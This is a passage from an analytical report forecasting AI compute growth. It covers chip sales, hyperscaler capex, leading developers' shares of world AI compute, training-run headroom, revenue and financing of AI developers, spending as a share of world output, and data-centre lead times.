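| 2 | 22.5 | 60 | 1.6x | 137 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 82.5 | 1.4x | 102 |

In year 1, spending grows 1.85x while sales of computing power grow 2.5x, because each unit costs less. In year 2, sales are flat and spending falls by about a quarter, but the total stock of computing power still grows 1.6x. Compute for training can therefore keep growing for years after spending peaks, though its growth rate halves within a year, from 0.4 orders of magnitude per year to 0.2.

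Prices don't always fall so smoothly, and spending that only covers higher prices doesn't add to the stock of compute. Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor, rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named higher memory and storage costs as one reason to expect faster capex growth in the first half of 2027.

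Capex also comes before the computing power it pays for, since companies spend on land, buildings and power equipment before they can switch on any chips. A developer that rents its chips, as Anthropic largely does, records the expense only when the capacity becomes available. A fall in capex would therefore take time to affect developers' bills.

### Had growth begun to slow by late 2026?

Chip sales are the only series here whose growth has clearly slowed, mostly between 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's compute bill and the four hyperscalers' capex grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. There is too little public data to tell whether growth in training compute has slowed.

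Epoch AI sees a hint of a further slowdown in chip sales since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Sales of Google's own AI chips, TPUs, were meanwhile growing very quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

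The four hyperscalers' capex plans imply that they will spend about as much in the fourth quarter as they did in the third. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the rest of the year. Their plans have been a poor guide to actual spending, however, since the companies raised them by about $90 billion between January and October. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Such delays slow the growth of computing power even when companies are willing to pay for more.

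Anthropic's contracts suggest that its compute bill will keep growing. At full delivery, which the company expects in December 2026, its agreement with SpaceXAI alone would cost about $3.1 billion a month, or over $9 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire bill for the third quarter, which may already include some of the SpaceXAI cost. However, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027.

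The clearest sign of a coming slowdown is that the capacity of the largest data centre is projected to fall behind its past trend of doubling every seven months. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that no site would pass it until October 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight would reach 2 million. On the past trend, the largest site would have almost 4 million by then. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend would give more than 5 million. Epoch AI's data covered only an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, so it could be missing a larger site. Developers could also use more compute than any one site has by spreading a training run across several sites.

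## How much more of the world's AI chips can leading developers take?

In the rising-share stage, the largest training run uses a growing fraction of the world's AI chips. That fraction rises when a developer obtains more of the world's AI compute, by outbidding other users or building its own data centres, or when it puts more of its compute into a single run. If a developer has 10% of the world's AI compute and its largest run uses a fifth of that, the run uses 2% of the world total. That share could grow 50-fold, or 1.7 OOMs, before the run used every AI chip in the world.

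In a 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that the fraction of the world's chips used by the largest training run could still rise by 3–4 OOMs, and that only 1–2 OOMs of this headroom would be left by 2030. If the headroom shrank steadily, by about 0.3 OOMs a year, roughly 2–3 OOMs would have been left at the end of 2025. In his full model, the largest run uses about 10% of global FLOP a few years after investors recognize AI's value. These were rough guesses, and he refers to both the world's "computer chips" and its "AI chips". The headroom would be larger if measured against all computer chips.

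### What the leading developers had at the end of 2025

OpenAI has disclosed the year-end power capacity of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW in 2025. Josh You converted the 2025 figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), using the power needs of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of chip generations.

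The number of chips running worldwide is harder to estimate, because buyers need time to install them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take six months, only about 12 million were. By one estimate, OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and the five best-resourced developers probably had less than half.

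In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates for each of the five. The table lists them alongside the 2024 estimates from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with shares calculated from a world total of 16 million.

| Developer | End of 2024, millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2025, millions | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of world total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
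| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 38% |

If the world total were 12 million, the five developers would have 51% by the same estimates. That overstates the change, because Epoch AI bases its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta on chips their parent companies have bought, and slower installation would reduce those figures too. The five developers' share still seems likely to be under half, but not by much.

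Some of the individual estimates are weak. The one for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. According to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI used the comparison to show that it was well ahead, so it had a reason to guess low. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 suggests that 1.4 GW may instead be too high, since the bill was less than half of OpenAI's, while 1.4 GW is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

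For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of their compute goes to frontier AI. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and serves some of Google DeepMind's models. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and ads to show users. Epoch AI's central guess is that each company's AI lab gets about half of its parent's operational compute, so neither lab could do much more than double its compute by taking over the rest.

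### How quickly could their share rise?

By the table's estimates, the five developers' compute grew about 4.2x in 2025 while the world's stock roughly tripled, so their combined share rose about 1.4x. OpenAI's share rose 1.5x, the rate Dean had projected for the leading company.

The trend is less certain than the match suggests. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending. This gave nearly the same figure for the end of 2025 but a higher one, about 0.51 million, for the end of 2024, which means OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2x in 2025 and its share hardly rose. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed its power figures directly, whereas estimating year-end chips from annual spending takes more assumptions.

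You illustrated what would happen if the faster trend continued. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and that theirs quadruples each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The companies' share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five, which You rounds to 2.5 years and 80%. He calls the illustration naive, and its results are very sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the companies' compute grew 3.5x a year instead of 4x, their share would take 4.5 years to double and would be only 43% after five.

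Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the leading developers' share to grow faster. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he said that the two companies were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40–50% of the compute added in 2027. He put the capacity added worldwide at roughly 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. If the two companies take 30%, 45% and then 75% of these additions, they get 56% of the capacity added over the three years. If their share reaches only 50% in 2028, they get 44%. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which would raise both figures somewhat. Whether the two companies reach a clear majority by the end of 2028 still depends heavily on their share of that year's additions.

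Patel himself doubts that the leading developers could take 70–80% of new compute at close to current prices. Compute costs about $10–15 million a year per megawatt, and he thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million to outbid everyone else. They could afford this only if their models kept earning much more per megawatt than rival models. He adds that safety rules, or the developers' own decisions to hold back their best models, could remove that advantage.

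How much leading developers can take also depends on the other companies that own chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, and long-term contracts already commit much of the remaining supply to other customers. Such contracts don't completely block developers from getting more chips. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor that could earn more by renting out the chips than by using them.

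A rise in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute doesn't translate directly into a larger training run, because each company trains its own models. If they split 80% of the world's compute equally, each would have 40%.

### How developers divide their compute

Most of a developer's compute goes to things other than final training runs, which produce the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. Final training runs for all the models it released cost about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the total.

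One run, GPT-4.5, made up most of that. It cost about $390 million, or 6% of the year's compute spending, taking the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price. The run lasted about four months, so it would have used around 17% of an average month's compute while it was under way. OpenAI could have made the run about six times as large (0.8 OOMs) by stopping everything else for those four months.

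Two Chinese developers disclosed similar proportions when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts final runs at 22.6% of research and development compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

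The largest run's share of a developer's compute doesn't always rise. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. Inference's share of OpenAI's compute also grew, from roughly a quarter in 2024 (measured by spending) to about half in 2025. Both changes left more room for a later run to grow.

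### What limits moving more compute into training?

Experiments are the largest competing use. Before a final run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. A company that skips this work risks spending its largest budget on a bad design. Companies behind the frontier can copy what has worked elsewhere, so they should be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit that pattern, but MiniMax does, although its share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models. Even with the benefit of others' discoveries, neither company used as much as a quarter of its research compute for final runs.

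Inference earns the money that pays for training. Patel says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt on compute that costs $10–15 million, so taking chips away from customers would soon reduce the training budget. He still expects training's share of compute to rise. According to The AI Corner's summary of the interview, the leading developers have put about 60% of their compute into training and 40% into inference, and Patel thinks their boards would rather build AGI than collect the profits. He acknowledges that most people in the industry disagree. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are some evidence for his view, since about two thirds of its compute bill went to training, research and internal use.

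AI systems that help with research use chips that could otherwise go to training runs. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, but a developer that gets more from running automated researchers than from training a bigger model will use its chips for the researchers.

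The location and type of a developer's chips further limit how much compute it can use in one training run. Anthropic's largest site, an Amazon campus in Indiana, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 40% of Anthropic's estimated total. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and combining all three types in one run would be a hard engineering problem.

The shares seen so far are not close to any of these limits. In an analysis based on spending up to mid-2025, Epoch AI judged that developers could keep growing their largest training runs 5x a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share of it.

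### How much headroom is left?

The remaining headroom can be estimated by comparing the largest known training run with the largest run that existing chips could support. The result below is an original estimate from published inputs. The number of operations in a run is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% for the main phase of training, so 25% is a reasonable middle value. In three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, 16 million H100-equivalents could then perform about 3.1 × 10^28 operations.

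The largest published estimate of the compute used in an actual training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run using every AI chip in the world would be about 62 times as large, which leaves room for 1.8 orders of magnitude of growth.

No single developer could get all those chips. In a study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about 10–40% of the available supply. The geometric mean of that range is 20%.

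| Chips used for three months | H100-equivalents, millions | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of the largest published run | Headroom, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operational AI chips | 16 | 3.1 × 10^28 | 62 | 1.8 |
| A fifth of them | 3.2 | 6.2 × 10^27 | 12 | 1.1 |
| All of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | 1.74 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Half of OpenAI's | 0.87 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

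Limiting the developer to a fifth of the world's chips removes 0.7 OOMs of headroom, whatever the other assumptions are. Each of those assumptions matters less. Utilisation of 15% instead of 25% would subtract 0.2 OOMs, and 35% would add 0.15. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed, would add up to 0.3. Doubling the length of the run would also add 0.3, but by using the chips for longer rather than taking a larger share of them.

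Two further considerations reduce the estimate. If a developer has trained an undisclosed model with three times the compute, it has already used 0.5 OOMs of the headroom. The estimate also compares a past run with the chips available at the end of 2025. If the run took place six months earlier, when the world had fewer chips, about 0.2 OOMs of the apparent headroom comes from growth in the world's stock since then.

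A fair central estimate of the headroom at the end of 2025 is 1 OOM, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.5. The low end applies if a developer gains no share of world compute and never puts more than half of its chips into one run. The high end applies if a developer gets about 40% of the world's chips and uses nearly all of them at once. Either way, the headroom was already about what Davidson expected for 2030. His figure of 10% of global FLOP gives a similar estimate. The largest published run used 1.6% of what the world's chips could do in three months, so reaching 10% would take another 0.8 OOMs.

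For a company of OpenAI's size, most of this headroom is compute it already has. Putting its whole fleet into one run would add 0.8 OOMs, while growing from 11% to 20% of the world's chips would add only 0.3. A developer can reassign its own chips much faster than it can win chips from competitors, so the largest run's share could rise abruptly rather than by a steady 0.3 OOMs a year.

Any rise in the largest run's share before the crossing begins leaves less headroom for the crossing itself. If the share rises by 0.3 OOMs a year from the end of 2025 and the crossing begins two years later, 1 OOM of headroom will have shrunk to 0.4. By the earlier formula, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs without help from automation would then take 9 years, compared with 7.5 years with the full OOM.

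## How far can total AI spending rise?

Once the largest developers stop gaining share of the world's AI chips, their compute grows only as fast as the industry's. How long the industry can keep growing depends partly on how much developers can spend, which is what they earn from customers plus what lenders and shareholders provide in expectation of future earnings. World output limits both sources, because only part of what people produce can go to AI.

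### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it was a year earlier, according to the amended filing for its share sale, as described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's figures come from press reports of an investor presentation, summarised in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026). Neither company's quarterly figures are audited.

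| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |

Press reports give different figures for OpenAI's loss. The higher figure is from the Financial Times, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

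OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September and no higher at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's plan. The source is a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary hostile to OpenAI. DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects $13 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, a similar rate of $52 billion a year. A $70 billion figure that circulated in September was too high, reportedly because it included partners' gross revenue.

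Over a longer period, revenue has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The combined figures are rough because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

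Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 2.4x in the second quarter to 1.5x in the third, although even 1.5x a quarter would compound to more than 4x a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. Some evidence against that is that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-term compute, which a company with idle capacity would have little reason to buy. However, it may have wanted some of the extra compute for research.

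AI revenue can grow for two reasons (You and Bye). If growth comes mostly from customers catching up with what existing models can do, it will fade within a few years. If it comes from each better model opening up new uses, it can continue for as long as models keep improving. Both have contributed so far, and we can't tell how much each has contributed from revenue figures alone.

Anthropic's revenue looks healthy relative to its compute bill. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). A compute bill of nearly $10 billion brought this down to about $1.70 in the third quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter, but would have made a profit without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. OpenAI expects about $35 billion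 of revenue in 2026 and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, so it takes in roughly 70 cents per dollar of compute and needs outside money for the rest.

Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its current bills. The amended filing puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Reports on the original filing gave lower totals because they counted fewer obligations. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) gives the minimum payments.

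The $895 billion in commitments would average about $45 billion a year if spread evenly over the two decades they cover, which is little more than Anthropic already spends. If most of it fell due within five years, the average would approach $180 billion a year. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending.

Revenue would have to grow as fast as compute spending to keep the present trend going. If Anthropic's compute bill keeps growing 4x a year and the ratio of revenue to compute stays the same, its revenue must rise from $68 billion a year to about $270 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two. The world's largest companies have annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. You and Bye calculate that frontier AI revenue growing 3x a year would match the world economy in about six years, which they offer to illustrate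 the growth rate, not as a forecast.

### What lenders and shareholders will finance

Borrowing lets developers get compute before they have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly that much debt to the project, and investors agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

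The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, reportedly up to $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection. Five data-centre projects borrowed another $15.2 billion, and Google covers part of the losses if the tenant that sublets to Anthropic stops paying rent.

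Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest, and the unprotected debt carries 8.5%. The difference raises the cost of compute modestly. Repaying a $30 billion loan in equal yearly payments over five years would cost $7.1 billion a year at the lower rate and $7.6 billion at the higher one, about 8% more. A developer whose spending triples every year could easily afford the higher payments. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all.

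Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case study is good evidence of this for sums in the tens of billions of dollars, but the companies involved hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of data centres through 2028. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt in up-front costs, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, 15 times the loans in the case study.

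OpenAI's plans are a harder test. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). By December the Wall Street Journal put it at around $750 billion, according to Freedom Bunker. The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in over the period.

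OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) and DonanımHaber. The 2027 forecast is based on revenue tripling to $105 billion. Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. It had raised about $15 billion of that by early December.

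A wider pullback could start with one developer that can't meet its payments. Developers owe fixed sums for years ahead, while their customers mostly pay for what they use and can stop at any time. If a large developer defaulted, lenders would have to sell its chips just as demand was falling. The lower prices would reduce the value of the collateral behind every similar loan. Broadcom and Google might have to cover losses on several deals at once, while their own sales to AI developers were shrinking. Their support therefore protects lenders well if one developer gets into trouble, but much less well in an industry-wide slump.

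Such a slump is also more plausible because suppliers are financing their own customers and large cloud companies are running out of spare cash. Nvidia, for example, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing capex.

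Investors were still willing to fund AI companies in late 2026. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The valuation was below the $1.8–2.0 trillion expectations Tully had cited three weeks earlier, but the shares sold above their advertised price range, and investors ordered nearly seven times the number on offer. OpenAI held over $100 billion in cash, enough for more than two years at its expected burn rate. Funding could plausibly support fast growth for another year or two, but it isn't guaranteed after that. The forum post *Trends in economic inputs to AI* argued in 2025 that AI companies might run into serious economic limits before 2033, and that public data couldn't show whether they would. Anthropic's filing has since provided much better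 data, but the answer still depends on future revenue.

The claim about takeoff requires spending to slow at a time that has little to do with how hard full automation is. A loss of confidence would cause that kind of slowdown.

### The share of world output

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI capex would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, or about 3% of US GDP. Capex by the largest cloud companies had been growing about 70% a year.

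Rounding the starting share up to 1%, the number of doublings left before AI reaches a ceiling of c% is log₂(c). The time needed is

years = ln(c) / ln(1.70 / g)

where g is the yearly growth multiple of world output, which is 1 if output is flat and 1.03 if it grows 3% a year.

| Ceiling, share of world output | Doublings left | OOMs left | Years if output is flat | Years if output grows 3% a year |
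|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

If AI spending kept growing by 0.23 OOMs a year from the end of 2026, it would reach 2% of world output in 2028, 5% in early 2030 and 10% in 2031. The ceiling on this share is very uncertain, but raising it fivefold delays the slowdown by only about three years. At the ceiling, spending growth would drop to 0.01 OOMs a year, the growth rate of the economy. Spending could also slow well before reaching any ceiling. If it doubled only every three years, it would take ten years to reach 10% of world output, even if world output stayed flat.

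The lower shares have some historical precedents. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years, and investment in American telecoms networks peaked at a little over 1% around 2000. British railway investment, however, reached roughly 7% of GDP in 1847 before collapsing. These are rounded estimates for single countries, so 3% of American GDP is the closer comparison for AI, although it overstates the American share because companies also build data centres abroad.

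On that basis, AI spending has already passed everything on the list except the railways. Spending 2% of world output on AI would take over 6% of American GDP if American companies paid for all of it, close to the railway peak. Spending 5% would take over 15%, so it would need either far more money from other countries or an economy that AI had already changed.

The forecasts behind the claim limit spending on individual training runs. The limit is roughly $200 billion in Bio Anchors and 1% of world output in Davidson's model, where spending doubles every three years until it reaches the limit. We can compare these limits with the table by assuming that the largest run takes a tenth of a year's total AI spending. The Bio Anchors limit then corresponds to total spending of about $2 trillion, or a little under 2% of world output, and Davidson's corresponds to 10%.

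### Can AI raise its own spending limit?

The main objection to assuming a fixed spending ceiling is that AI that replaces human work earns more revenue and makes the economy larger, so the money available for compute could rise sharply as full automation approaches. If so, a late surge in spending could make takeoff fast even with a high compute requirement.

At Davidson's 20% threshold, AI in full use would be worth about $10 trillion a year. If AI companies captured a fifth of that, they would earn $2 trillion a year, twice the capex of 2026, and if they captured half, five times that capex. Spending up to a 5% ceiling might therefore be affordable around the start of the crossing, even if it looks impossible today.

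Davidson includes two such effects. One is the "wake up" to AI's value. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he reasons that AI short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment at the time of writing was in the tens of billions, so spending should jump when people notice the difference. He says the money could come from developers' revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, but he estimates the overall growth rate without modelling either source. After the wake-up, human effort and equipment for chip research grow about 17% a year instead of 4%, and research labour on algorithms grows 25% instead of 20%.

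The other effect works through economic growth. In a simplified version of his model, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least

1 / (1 − x)

because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Running many more AI systems than there were workers can raise output further, up to about 1 / (1 − x)³ on Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks hold the economy back.

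| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Rise in a ceiling fixed as a share of output, OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 50% | 2 to 8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 75% | 4 to 64 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

Faster economic growth also directly raises the growth rate of AI spending. If the economy's growth rate rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster.

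These multipliers apply only once businesses use the AI, and Davidson's model leaves out the delay before they do. If developers cross the gap in five years but use takes about ten years to spread, as he guesses, much of the extra output would come too late to pay for the crossing. Investors can lend earlier, against what they expect AI to earn, so the wake-up is the more serious threat to the claim.

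But the wake-up seems to have come well before 6% of tasks were automated, which is where Davidson placed it. He estimated that automating even 1% would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in 2026. By that measure AI was still below 1%, although revenue understates its value to users. Capex was nonetheless growing 70% a year, while Davidson expected world spending on chips to grow only about 25% a year after the wake-up.

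The more AI spending surges before the crossing, the less room it has to grow during the crossing. If AI already takes 5% of world output when the crossing begins, for example, its share can double only once before reaching a 10% ceiling. A higher compute requirement does give the surge more time to finish before the crossing, as claimed.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, supports a much larger surge. It links investment in compute to the tasks that AI can automate and the resulting output, then calculates the optimal level of investment, assuming those gains can be foreseen. The optimal plan is to invest about $25 trillion immediately, which is around 25 times the capex of 2026 and more than a fifth of world output. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues more mildly that if AI can raise productivity across the economy, it will be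 worth trillions of dollars and justify very large investments. The report also lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons for growth to slow before 2030.

Investors don't know in advance whether such gains will come, so they have good reason to proceed in steps. A made-up example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose that $25 trillion of compute has a 20% chance of producing full automation worth $200 trillion, and is otherwise worthless. Investing everything at once has an expected profit of

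0.2 × 200 − 25 = $15 trillion

Now suppose that spending the first $1 trillion would reveal whether the plan can work. Investors could then stop if the answer was no, and their expected profit would be

0.2 × (200 − 24) − 1 = $34 trillion

Going step by step is better unless the delay destroys about half the prize. Real lenders behave similarly. In Anthropic's TPU deal, the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive.

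The example also shows why caution may not last. If the chance of success is 90%, investing everything at once yields an expected $155 trillion, while investing step by step yields $157 trillion. Investing everything immediately becomes the better choice if delay costs investors little more than 1% of the prize, and competition between companies or countries could easily make delay that costly. So uncertainty explains why investors are not spending $25 trillion today, but it gives much less reason to expect restraint when AI is visibly close to full automation.

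A late takeoff could therefore be fast. Suppose that AI spending levels off at 1% of world output because revenue disappoints, and that investors later raise it to 10% because AI systems have improved. Effective compute then gains an extra order of magnitude (OOM) during takeoff. Davidson uses a growth rate of 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest run's share of chips has stopped rising, and at that rate the surge saves up to 2.5 years. His rate includes growth in world spending on chips. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, his other rates would give about 0.25 OOMs a year, and the surge would save up to four years. If algorithms still improve threefold a year and FLOP per dollar keeps rising at its recent rate, effective compute grows about 0.6 OOMs a year without any growth in spending, and the surge saves only about 1.6 years.

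How much time a surge in investment saves depends on how quickly factories and power companies can turn the money into working chips. The surge would also have to come early in the takeoff. If investors wait until AI can do 80% of cognitive tasks, their money can speed up only the small part of the takeoff that remains.

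## When will the growth of computing power slow?

Developers who can pay for more computing power may still wait years for it, because someone has to build the data centres, power plants and chip factories first. In a September 2025 post for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argued that these waits get longer as projects get larger, and that this will soon slow the growth of compute.

### Lead times

Edelman and Ho define lead time as the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying the model. Larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

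| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

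They estimate that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year, but elsewhere in the post they treat eight months as the central figure and call four months plausible. The table fits a year better only because it includes the new factory. A straight line through the midpoints rises by about 12 months per tenfold increase, or about nine without the factory.

Growth slows partly because lead times keep increasing. If every project took the same three years, developers could still start a larger one each year, and compute would grow as fast as before, only three years late. Growth also slows because, as Edelman and Ho expect, investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. They point out that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

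Their example is OpenAI, which they estimated had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay this to around 2035. Our own reconstruction gives nearly the same dates. Suppose OpenAI starts with $15 billion of compute in mid-2025 and expands it 2.2x in each round of investment. The first round takes a year, and each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the length of a round. Since 2.2x is 0.34 orders of magnitude, each round takes 0.34 years longer than the last.

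| Round | Length, years | Compute at the end, $ billion | End date | End date if every round took a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 33 | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 73 | late 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 160 | mid-2029 | mid-2028 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 351 | mid-2031 | mid-2029 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 773 | late 2033 | mid-2030 |

The total reaches $1 trillion a third of the way through the sixth round, in late 2034, compared with late 2030 if rounds don't get longer. Growth falls from 2.2x a year to 1.4x by the fifth round. The four-year delay shrinks to 2.7 years if each tenfold increase adds eight months, and to 1.3 years if it adds four months.

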